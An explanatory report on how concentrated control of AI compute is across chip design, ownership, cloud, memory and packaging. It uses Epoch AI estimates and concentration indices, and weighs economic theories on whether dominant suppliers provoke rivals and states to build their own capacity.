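# Does concentrated control of AI compute provoke rivals and states to build their own?

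## What would count as a response to concentrated compute?

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised data-centre chips that companies use to train and run AI models. A handful of firms own most of it, the American firm Nvidia designs most of the chips, and a few governments can stop other countries from buying them. Economists and scholars of international relations have often expected this kind of power to provoke a response, in which customers look for other suppliers or become suppliers themselves, and states that fear being cut off build capacity at home. Large technology firms now design their own chips, and several governments have started national computing programmes. It is much harder to tell whether concentration provoked these efforts, and whether they have reduced anyone's control.

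### Why AI developers need so much compute

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train the most capable AI models. They use compute for research experiments, for the long training runs that produce a finished model, and for inference, which means answering users' requests. Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Its computing power grew roughly 17-fold in those two years, faster than its electricity use, because chips improved. In 2025 about half of that computing power went to research and training, and the other half to serving around a billion users.

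Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's seventh-generation chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit leaves out software, memory and how close to its peak a chip runs in practice. On this measure, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, but the margins of error are wide enough that either could have been ahead.

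Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers accounted for under half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used to rank posts and advertisements, run smaller companies' models, or generate images and sound, so whoever controls compute has power over these uses as well as the race to build the best model.

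### Who controls each layer

Model developers are at the top of the supply chain, and the two best-known independent ones own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own enormous amounts of hardware, but they have to share it with their parent companies' other businesses.

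The owners of cloud services and data centres come next. The largest are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle). Epoch AI estimates that together they own about 70% of the world's AI compute. New cloud companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, mainly rent out AI chips.

Nvidia dominates chip design. It sells merchant chips, which any buyer may order, and its nearest rival in that market is AMD. OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* explains that part of Nvidia's hold comes from CUDA, the software programmers use to work with its chips, which has become the industry standard. Google and Amazon have designed custom chips, the TPU and the Trainium, for their own data centres.

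TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the chips for nearly all of these designers. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only firm to have commercialised the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one AI chip by laying them side by side on a thin sheet of silicon with very short connections. The memory, a stacked type called high-bandwidth memory, comes from three firms: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

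The scarce part of this chain changes from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging limited chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then became the limit, with all three makers effectively sold out and the shortage likely to last through 2027. Processor wafers were easier to get. The four leading American designers used only about 11 per cent of the most advanced ones, so they could outbid the makers of phones and personal computers. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory go almost entirely to AI, so there are few other customers to outbid.

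Electricity is the bottom layer of the compute supply chain. No firm controls the global supply, and the difficulty is usually finding enough steady power where the local grid is already busy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have dealt with this by buying stakes in energy suppliers or signing long-term contracts with them.

Control is generally tighter further down the AI supply chain, towards the hardware. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a preprint by an economist at the State University of New York, measures each layer on one scale and finds that the use of models is the least concentrated, although most public argument about competition is about models. Some firms also own parts of several layers. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divides the AI business into compute, infrastructure,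 data tools, models and applications. It uses company filings to show that the big American firms each worked in about two of these layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. Google trains models, owns data centres and designs chips, so it can buy from Nvidia, compete with Nvidia and rent computing capacity to Anthropic at the same time.

### Owning chips, designing chips, and deciding who may buy them

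An owner of chips decides who may rent them, for how long and at what price. This power most directly affects developers without their own data centres, and it lasts as long as the chips stay useful.

A chip designer such as Nvidia has power over its customers at the point of sale, when it sets the price and, if chips are short, the order in which customers receive them, but it does not own the chips afterwards. It can also reserve scarce parts ahead of others. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters of 2026, and the company attributed the latest jump mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Competition lawyers call it foreclosure when a firm uses control of an input to deny it to rivals or worsen their terms. Large advance orders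 can have that effect, but a company that expects to sell many chips would place them anyway, so the total does not show whether these orders are foreclosure or ordinary purchasing.

States have another kind of power, since they can forbid a sale between two willing parties, even when neither is from their own country. In December 2024 Samsung, a Korean company, shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers. A new round of American export controls then closed that market to it. A state can also have legal power over a finished data centre abroad if one of its companies runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked at 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of them by number and 48 per cent by value. The paper offers the figure as a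 first estimate, because its data stop in 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for more than a third of the value. It adds that a legal claim over a company does not amount to control over its machines, which depends on enforcement and on the company's cooperation. Even so, having a data centre on its soil does not by itself give a government sovereign compute, meaning capacity that it owns, controls or can be sure of using.

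Different parties often hold these powers. Microsoft owns a vast number of chips that Nvidia designed. The American government can tell both companies where the chips may go, even if it owns and designs none. A newcomer that escapes one sort of control may remain under another. For example, a company that stops buying from Nvidia and designs its own chip still has to wait for manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

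### A claim that can fail

The claim being tested is that when a few actors control compute, others face higher prices or a greater risk of losing access (motive), so they add supply they would not otherwise have added (response), and the leaders' share or power then falls (effect). If any of these links fails at a given layer, the claim fails there.

The motive can be price. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so its customers paid about four dollars for every dollar of direct production cost. Some of that margin pays for research, and a superior product can earn a high margin without any misuse of power, but the margin is still a rough measure of what a buyer might save by finding another source. Akimitsu thinks that for upstream inputs, price is less of a worry than losing supply. If an input makes up a small part of a product's cost, a rise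 in its price hardly matters, but losing the input stops production. This argument fits gallium, a metal whose supply China dominates, better than it fits memory, which made up about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip by the end of 2025.

Fear of a cut-off became more concrete in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, take this as proof that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing state can revoke in days. But the directive concerned models, so a country with its own data centres would have lost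 them too. Domestic chips do allow a country to fall back on open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this as a hedge.

Ordinary scarcity can look like this kind of motive. A company that cannot get chips because memory makers have sold out has a good reason to look elsewhere, but nobody has used power against it.

New capacity counts as a response to concentrated compute only if it would not exist had control been spread more widely. This is called countervailing entry, and it can be hard to identify, as custom chips show. Google and Amazon may want to pay Nvidia less, but the OECD also traces their chip programmes to a wish to use less electricity, which would be a reason to build chips even in a market with ten equal sellers.

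The effect link has to be checked separately for share and for power. If a leader doubles its output and everyone else does too, the others' growth has kept the leader's share from rising but hasn't reduced it. A leader's power can also fall while its share stays the same, if customers get better terms by threatening to leave. And a response may reduce concentration at one layer while preserving or increasing it at another. Every TPU that Google installs in place of an Nvidia chip weakens Nvidia's position in chip design but leaves Google's share of the world's compute the same or larger.

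### The possible responses

The most direct response is to make one's own chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The third-quarter shipments exceeded all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

A buyer without the money or skill for that can back a new supplier, as OpenAI did when it signed a large supply deal with AMD. Backing an established supplier is different. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the ASML machines. That would add memory for everyone, but it would also enlarge one of the three firms that already control the memory supply.

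Joining an alliance spreads the cost of building compute. One example among states is the European Union's AI Factories, a programme of shared computing centres. States that build alone face what Frost and colleagues describe as a trade-off between resilience and paying the same fixed costs many times over.

Those who cannot build their own compute may ask a regulator or a state to act. According to Tech Policy Press, the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of European ownership and location to restrict the use of foreign providers for sensitive work. Competition authorities have done less, and the OECD describes enforcement in its member countries as limited so far, with some investigations under way. These actions can weaken a leader without adding any chips, so they count as responses even though they are not market entry.

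Aligning with the leader means giving up some independence in return for compute. Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business as its main training partner. From the stronger side, this is co-option, which means drawing a possible rival into partnership or dependence. Governments can do something similar when they buy the "sovereign AI" packages that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now sell. These packages give a country more say over its infrastructure and data, but Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, concludes that they often rearrange its dependencies.

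Doing nothing is probably the most common response among states. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found cloud regions with AI chips in only 33 countries. Companies and universities elsewhere may be content to rent computing power from abroad, and a government without a data centre may still have considered building one. Still, most countries have not resisted concentration, at least not by building, so anyone who argues that concentration provokes resistance has to explain who will resist.

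### Would it have happened anyway?

The main rival explanation, which has considerable support, is that demand for AI would have drawn in new suppliers regardless of who controlled the existing ones. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI names Anthropic's and OpenAI's purchases as the most likely cause of a rise of about 30 per cent in the hourly price of AI chips this year. Such a price rise attracts new suppliers even to a market that already has many sellers. The world's stock of AI compute also roughly tripled in 2025, and with that much growth AMD, the neoclouds and the custom-chip programmes could all have expanded quickly even if nobody had set out to escape Nvidia.

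So an entrant's growth alone is weak evidence for either explanation. A buyer that accepts a slower or more expensive chip to depend less on Nvidia is better evidence of a response to control, but only if it could have bought Nvidia's chip instead. If Nvidia's faster chips had sold out, a shortage would lead to the same purchase.

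## How concentrated is control of AI compute, and how is it measured?

To judge whether any response has weakened the leaders' hold on compute, we need to know how strong that hold was. Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, and almost never who ends up with them, so the public figures are estimates. The most detailed come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate databases of chip sales, chip owners and chip users. Control looks moderately concentrated in one database and extremely concentrated in another.

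### What an H100-equivalent counts and misses

The H100-equivalent (H100e) compares chips by their peak rate of eight-bit calculations, which use numbers eight binary digits long. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion a second. Amazon's Trainium2 can do about 1,299 trillion, so it counts as roughly 0.66 H100e. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, count as about 2.5 in their most common form. Epoch AI uses eight-bit numbers because the major AI companies now use them widely to train and run models. Another number length would usually give similar ratios, since a chip can generally do twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

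The H100e unit counts a chip's peak speed but not its memory, so it can hide large differences between chips, which often sit idle while they wait for data. Nvidia's H200 and H100 each count as exactly one H100e because their peak speeds are the same, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory and the H100 has 80, a difference that matters a great deal for running large models.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a newer measure, the Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while eight-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. With a gap that large, a company's share of the world's H100e could be well above or below its share of the capacity to serve users.

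### How Epoch AI estimates sales, owners and users

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sold from the company's reported revenue for AI computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. It subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, divides the rest among chip models using executives' comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by its estimated price, which is between $25,000 and $32,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2024. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates how much Google paid Broadcom and the price of each TPU, which it calculates by adding Broadcom's likely profit to the estimated manufacturing cost.

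One good outside check on Epoch AI's model is a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation and three million Blackwells, excluding sales to China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because a Blackwell counts for much more compute than an H100-generation chip, using Huang's figures would add nearly 0.9 million H100e to Nvidia's total and raise its share of the world's compute by one or two percentage points. The model's error could be smaller, since some of the Blackwells it misses may be weaker versions.

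Estimates for other designers are less certain. Epoch AI gives most chip counts a 90 per cent interval that runs from about a third below the central figure to half above it. It has the least confidence in its numbers for Amazon. In March 2026 it cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. The cut removed about 0.7 million H100e, or between 3 and 4 per cent of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

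To work out who owns the chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. For 2025 it put Microsoft at about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta at 13, Amazon and Google at 9 each, and Oracle at 7 or 8. It assumes these companies get 3 to 6 per cent more chips per dollar than the average buyer, because they reportedly pay 5 to 10 per cent less than neoclouds do. It assigns custom chips to the company that designed them. If outside investors co-own a data centre, Epoch AI still counts all of it towards the technology company, because it aims to show who controls the compute.

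How much compute each developer uses is the hardest thing to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts into 1.74 million H100 equivalents, assuming that its fleet has the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales. A second calculation, from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million. For Anthropic, the main evidence is an investor memo by OpenAI, its direct competitor, that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI describes its estimate of how Google divides its fleet among the laboratory, cloud customers and products such as advertising as significant guesswork.

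Sales figures overstate how much compute is in use. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware, often to a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may take weeks or months more to reach a working data centre. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running at that point if the delay is three months, and only about 12 million if it is six months. The delay matters more when a fleet is growing quickly. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but in the later user estimates Epoch AI assumes that only about 3.4 million were switched on.

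### Owners, designers and users

The five hyperscalers owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In an earlier edition of the same estimate, the share rose from about 60 per cent to about two-thirds. Part of the difference probably comes from a correction in April 2026, when Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and cut the world total by about 5 per cent. Two-thirds of the old total is about 70 per cent of the corrected one. The share rises in both editions, but a difference of a few points between two published figures may reflect only a change in how chips were counted.

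Google owns the most AI compute, about a quarter of the world total according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). About three-quarters of its fleet is its own TPUs. Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 0.85 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, around 4 per cent of the total.

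Chip design is far more concentrated. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e, about 65 per cent of the total, and Google's TPUs came to about 3.7 million, or 18 per cent. These are shares of all chips sold since 2022, but about two-thirds of that stock was less than a year old because the total tripled in 2025. In charts that start in 2022, part of the steep fall in Nvidia's share comes from gaps in the data rather than new competition. Epoch AI's data cover Google's TPUs only from 2023 and other designers' chips only from 2024, so Nvidia appears to have 100 per cent of the market in 2022, even though Google already had TPUs.

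The gap between Nvidia and Google is much wider in money than in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025. Nvidia took in $111 billion from AI computing products in nine months of that year. Google pays much closer to the cost of production than Nvidia's customers do, so each dollar buys it more computing power. Measuring the market by revenue therefore makes Nvidia look more dominant than counting H100e does.

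Epoch AI's central estimates and 90 per cent intervals for users at the end of 2025 are below. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI and now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | H100e in use (millions) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

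Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its own laboratory probably had slightly less available than OpenAI. It is also sometimes unclear which company's use to count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and counting that compute as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. Epoch AI leaves it out, partly because OpenAI may not be able to reassign those chips to research.

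A frontier developer can even own chips that a direct competitor uses. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e that xAI had built for itself, and part of its successor. SpaceX still owns the machines and can decide whether to renew, but Anthropic decides what to run on them. These chips would therefore correctly count toward SpaceX's share of compute if measured by ownership, and toward Anthropic's if measured by use.

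The shares are for the end of 2025, because Epoch AI had not finalised its ownership data for early 2026, and they have probably changed since. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold and Anthropic's between five- and sixfold, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic may therefore be closer to OpenAI now than the table shows. On the design side, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in that quarter had more than half the computing power of all the TPUs Google owned nine months earlier. Anthropic may own some of them, since Broadcom planned to start selling it TPUs in 2026.

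### Putting the layers on one scale

Economists often reduce a list of shares to one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms with the same score. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones, so when a source groups small firms as "other", leaving them out of the sum gives a lower bound that is often close to the true value. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

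Squaring the owners' shares gives 625 for Google, which has 25 per cent, and 132 for Meta, which has 11.5 per cent. The hyperscalers together have 71 per cent, which leaves 34.5 per cent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. An equal split among those three would give the smallest possible total for the five companies, about 1,150. An uneven split is more likely, since Microsoft buys the most Nvidia chips. If Microsoft has 17 per cent, Amazon 12.5 and Oracle 5, the total is about 1,230. No other owner is likely to have more than 5 per cent, so the remaining 29 per cent would add at most 145 points and leave the index below 1,400.

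Among chip designers, squaring Nvidia's 65% share and Google's 18% share and adding the results gives a concentration index of about 4,550 (4,225 + 324). Even if a single company had designed all the remaining chips, the index would rise only to about 4,840, roughly the concentration of a market with two equal firms.

Concentration among users of compute depends almost entirely on how the market is defined. The five frontier developers had about 11, 10, 7, 6 and 4 per cent of the 16 million H100e that were probably running, which gives an index of only 325. If just 12 million were running, the index is about 580. If the market includes only the compute available to these five developers, their shares become 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 per cent, and the index rises to about 2,220. The index for five firms can never be below 2,000, so this narrower market was bound to count as highly concentrated.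 The broader market is relevant to whether frontier developers are squeezing out other users of AI chips, and the narrower one to how many organisations can train the most capable models.

Akimitsu applied the same index to the rest of the supply chain in 2026, and similarly did not square the shares of unnamed small firms. The table combines those results with the calculations above. The rows on use, ownership and chip design are based on Epoch AI's data, and the others are Akimitsu's.

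| Layer | What the shares measure | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by the five frontier developers | H100e running at the end of 2025 | OpenAI, 11% | at least 325 |
| Ownership | H100e sold by the end of 2025 | Google, 25% | about 1,230 |
| Cloud services | revenue in 2025 | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | market share in 2025 | top firm, 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip design | H100e sold by the end of 2025 | Nvidia, 65% | at least 4,550 |
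| Advanced packaging | market share in 2025 | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | number of suppliers | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

The cloud figure is based on shares of revenue from all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary websites and databases, and Akimitsu labels it a stand-in for installed computing capacity. It also leaves out Meta, which is one of the largest owners of AI chips but has no cloud business. The cloud figure is close to the ownership figure partly by coincidence.

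AI compute is only moderately concentrated among owners but very concentrated among countries. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Squared, that share alone adds almost 5,200 to the concentration index. Akimitsu found the same pattern in frontier models, with an index near 500 by company and above 5,000 by the developers' home country. The country figure is the relevant one for a foreign government worried about export rules.

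### Why a high score is not the same as market power

Many economists distrust this kind of measurement. Akimitsu cites Carl Shapiro, who argued in 2019 that concentration is not by itself a reliable sign of market power. A firm may have a large share because it is more efficient, and a badly defined market can make a share look misleadingly large or small. Akimitsu replies that each layer is a single step in making an AI system, with few or no substitutes, so the markets are defined correctly.

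That answers half of Shapiro's objection. Nobody can print the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, so an index of 10,000 fairly describes chipmakers' dependence on one supplier. It does not show how ASML became the only supplier or whether it overcharges. The reply is weaker for chip design, where the market's boundary is in dispute. Akimitsu reports an analysts' estimate that one firm supplies 86 per cent of AI accelerators, which would give an index of at least 7,400, against 4,550 from Epoch AI's data. One likely reason for the gap is that analysts treat custom chips differently. Whether a TPU belongs in the same market as an Nvidia chip depends on whether the buyer can choose between them. Anthropic can, since it rents both, but a small company whose programmers know only CUDA probably can't, at least not soon.

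A low score can also be misleading, because large and small buyers have different numbers of suppliers to choose from. Ownership of compute looks fairly competitive at 1,230, but OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, twice CoreWeave's entire fleet. A customer that large has to rent most of its compute from a hyperscaler, and Meta was not renting out its chips in 2025, which left four hyperscalers to choose from. A university that wants a few hundred chips can choose from dozens of neoclouds.

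### What shares leave out

Shares of installed chips reflect past purchases, and in a market growing this quickly, contracts signed today may matter more. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach more than ten gigawatts in 2027, at least five times what it had at the end of 2025. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20 per cent of the world's compute and their use grew a third faster than the total, they would have 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. Epoch AI does not present this as a forecast, and growth on that scale would need extraordinary sums of money.

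Contracts are also a poor guide to when capacity arrives. Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave in 2025, worth about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's accounts imply that in early 2026 Meta was spending at a rate of at most $0.8 billion a year, because most of the capacity was not yet running. Adding announced contracts to installed chips would therefore overstate the compute a developer can currently use.

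A lack of electricity can delay a data centre even after its owner has bought the chips. Akimitsu reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008, and that projects totalling about 2,600 gigawatts are waiting to connect. These figures cover power plants, so they show how slowly new supply arrives, not how long a data centre must wait for a connection. Still, a company that already has a large connection has an advantage that chip counts don't measure, and a newcomer may be unable to avoid the delay even with plenty of money.

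Packaging capacity matters in a similar way, one step earlier. TSMC's 90 per cent share shows how much the designers depend on it, but not how it divides production slots among Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and others, which helps determine how many chips each can sell a year later. Nvidia's large advance commitments to suppliers give some indication of its allocation, but much of that money is for memory. An analyst cited by Epoch AI claims that Google has had to buy many Nvidia chips because it could not get enough TPUs. If that is true, Nvidia's share partly reflects how many TPUs the supply chain could produce, and would overstate how many Nvidia chips Google wanted.

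The most direct measure of access would be how long different customers wait for the same chip, but sellers have little reason to publish wait times. Rental prices are the nearest substitute. Renting an H100 for a year cost about $3 an hour in 2023, during a widespread shortage, and a little over $2 in 2024 as supply improved. Prices rose again in 2026 as supply tightened. However, these prices are averages, and in a shortage a favoured customer may pay the same as everyone else but get its chips first.

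## When does economic theory predict that a dominant supplier attracts rivals?

A customer that depends on one supplier has a reason to look for another, but may not be able to find or create one. Economists have argued since the 1950s about how often a seller's power leads others to check it. Much depends on how large the seller's customers are and how the seller responds when one threatens to leave.

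### Countervailing power

John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist at Harvard, thought dominant suppliers often attract rivals. In *American Capitalism* (1952) he argued that when a few large sellers have stopped competing hard with each other, their large customers and suppliers keep them in check, which he called countervailing power. Vance (1954), in *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power*, a Marxist attack on the book, quotes its central claim that private economic power "begets" the power that restrains it. According to Galbraith, a seller's monopoly profits give its customers an incentive to become stronger, both to protect themselves from high prices and to win part of the profit. The American retailer Sears, for example, used its buying power to get tyres for 29 to 40 per cent less than the market price.

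Galbraith accepted that countervailing power does not always appear, because customers must be able to organise. Farmers found this hard. When they sold their crops jointly, they had to hold some back to raise the price, and a farmer outside the group could sell everything at that price. Cooperatives that bought feed and fuel did better because they could keep the savings for their members. AI developers that designed a chip together would resemble the buying cooperatives, as long as only members could use the chip. But if Nvidia responded by cutting its price for everyone, companies that had paid nothing towards the project would benefit too, so each developer would have a reason to let the others pay.

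George Stigler replied to Galbraith in *The Economist Plays with Blocs* (1954) that nothing guarantees countervailing power will appear where it is needed. Galbraith had found markets with strong sellers and strong buyers, but had not explained why one should regularly produce the other. Stigler also doubted that the public would benefit, since a strong buyer and a strong seller can divide the monopoly profit. A hyperscaler that gets a discount on Nvidia's chips, for instance, need not lower its cloud prices.

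Galbraith himself pointed out another limit to the theory. He thought that countervailing power disappears when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with more customers than it can serve has no need to make concessions to any of them. Buyers may then do best to join forces with the seller. The sold-out market for AI memory looks much like this, and customers' reported offers to pay for new SK Hynix production lines fit his prediction. By the same reasoning, buyers' bargaining power there should be weak until supply catches up. But a shortage also raises prices, which makes it more attractive for customers to become producers.

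### When making a chip is cheaper than buying one

A company can expect to profit from entering a market only if its expected margin per unit, multiplied by the number of units it expects to sell, exceeds its fixed cost. The fixed cost is what it must spend however much it produces, such as the cost of designing a chip. A merchant chip company such as AMD has to guess both the margin and the volume. Its margin depends on the price customers will pay after it enters, which may be well below today's, and its volume depends on how many customers it can win from Nvidia.

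A hyperscaler designing a chip for its own data centres faces less risk, because it already has a customer. It only needs to know whether making the chips costs less than buying them. If *F* is the fixed cost of the design, *p* the price of a merchant chip, *c* the cost of producing one of its own chips with equal output, and *q* the number it needs, then buying costs *pq* and making costs *F + cq*. The two are equal at the threshold

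q* = F / (p − c)

A company that needs more than q* chips saves money by making its own. Suppose a merchant chip costs $30,000, and the company can produce an equivalent for $15,000 after spending $3 billion on design. Each chip then saves $15,000, so the company needs 200,000 of them to recover the design cost. If the seller cuts its price to $20,000, each chip saves only $5,000 and the threshold rises to 600,000. The table shows how the threshold changes with the assumptions, all of which are invented.

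| Case | Merchant price | Own cost per equivalent chip | Fixed cost | Threshold (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $30,000 | $15,000 | $3 billion | 200,000 |
| Merchant seller cuts its price | $20,000 | $15,000 | $3 billion | 600,000 |
| Own chip does three-quarters of the work | $30,000 | $20,000 | $3 billion | 300,000 |
| Rewriting software costs $1 billion more | $30,000 | $15,000 | $4 billion | about 267,000 |
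| Fixed cost is much lower | $30,000 | $15,000 | $0.5 billion | about 33,000 |

The last row matters because companies rarely publish what their chips cost to develop. The OECD describes chip design in general as taking thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, so $3 billion would also have to cover costs such as software, testing and failed attempts. With a fixed cost of $0.5 billion, many more companies could afford to enter. But the OECD finds that only the largest technology firms active in AI have used custom chips in their services, which it attributes partly to the very high upfront costs of design and manufacture.

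Epoch AI's estimates of compute fleets for the end of 2025 give a rough idea of which companies are large enough to enter. If the chip in the example is as powerful as one Nvidia Blackwell, or about 2.5 H100e, then 200,000 chips are 0.5 million H100e and 600,000 are 1.5 million. All five of the largest frontier developers used more than the lower amount, but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind used more than the higher one. This comparison makes entry look easier than it is, because the companies built up their fleets over several generations of chips, while the fixed cost covers only one design. They would have to spend much of it again to keep up with the next generation.

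The threshold also means that entry in chip design can make the ownership of compute more concentrated. In the example, a company that makes a million chips for itself pays $18,000 for each, including its share of the design cost, while a company below the threshold pays $30,000. If companies making their own chips at $18,000 accounted for half of the world's spending on AI chips, they would get 62.5 per cent of the chips. Nvidia would have lost much of its market to new designers, but the largest owners would have increased their lead over everyone else. Smaller companies would share the benefit only if competition forced the owners to rent out their chips more cheaply.

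### When a threat is enough

A large buyer may be able to get a lower price without making the input itself. Katz (1987), in *The Welfare Effects of Third-Degree Price Discrimination*, studied a monopoly supplier whose customers differ in their ability to produce the input. O'Brien (2002), in *The Welfare Effects of Third Degree Price Discrimination In Intermediate Good Markets*, describes the model using a chain store and an independent retailer that buy from the same supplier. The chain can pay a fixed cost to get the input more cheaply elsewhere, and it can spread that cost over more sales. The supplier therefore has to offer the chain a price that makes staying at least as profitable as leaving. The independent has no such alternative, so the supplier can charge it more.

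Leaving aside competition between the buyers, the highest price a company will accept before making its own chip is *c + F/q*. With the illustrative figures, that is $22,500 for a buyer of 400,000 chips and $18,000 for a buyer of a million. A buyer of 50,000 would have to spend $75,000 on each chip it made, so it cannot credibly threaten to make its own and pays the full $30,000. By charging each buyer no more than its limit, the supplier can keep its entire market share, and no buyer makes its own chip.

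Katz found that when buyers compete with each other, under reasonable assumptions, letting the supplier charge them different prices raises the price for every buyer, including the largest. In O'Brien's version of the model, charging the independent a high price weakens it as a competitor, so the chain earns more and will accept a higher price before leaving the supplier. High chip prices for neoclouds would similarly protect the hyperscalers' cloud businesses and make them more willing to pay Nvidia's prices.

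O'Brien, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that the result often reverses if the large buyer would lose money by carrying out its threat. Buyers then bargain harder when prices can differ, because a company that agrees to pay more falls behind rivals that refuse. A rule requiring one price for everyone removes that reason to resist, so prices would often rise. A ban on special discounts from Nvidia could therefore help or hurt small buyers, depending partly on whether the hyperscalers could profitably replace its chips.

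Hyperscalers reportedly get a discount on Nvidia's chips, as Katz's model predicts. But the discount is weak evidence for the model, because sellers commonly discount large orders. O'Brien lists other sources of bargaining power, such as being able to wait longer for a deal or losing less if the talks fail.

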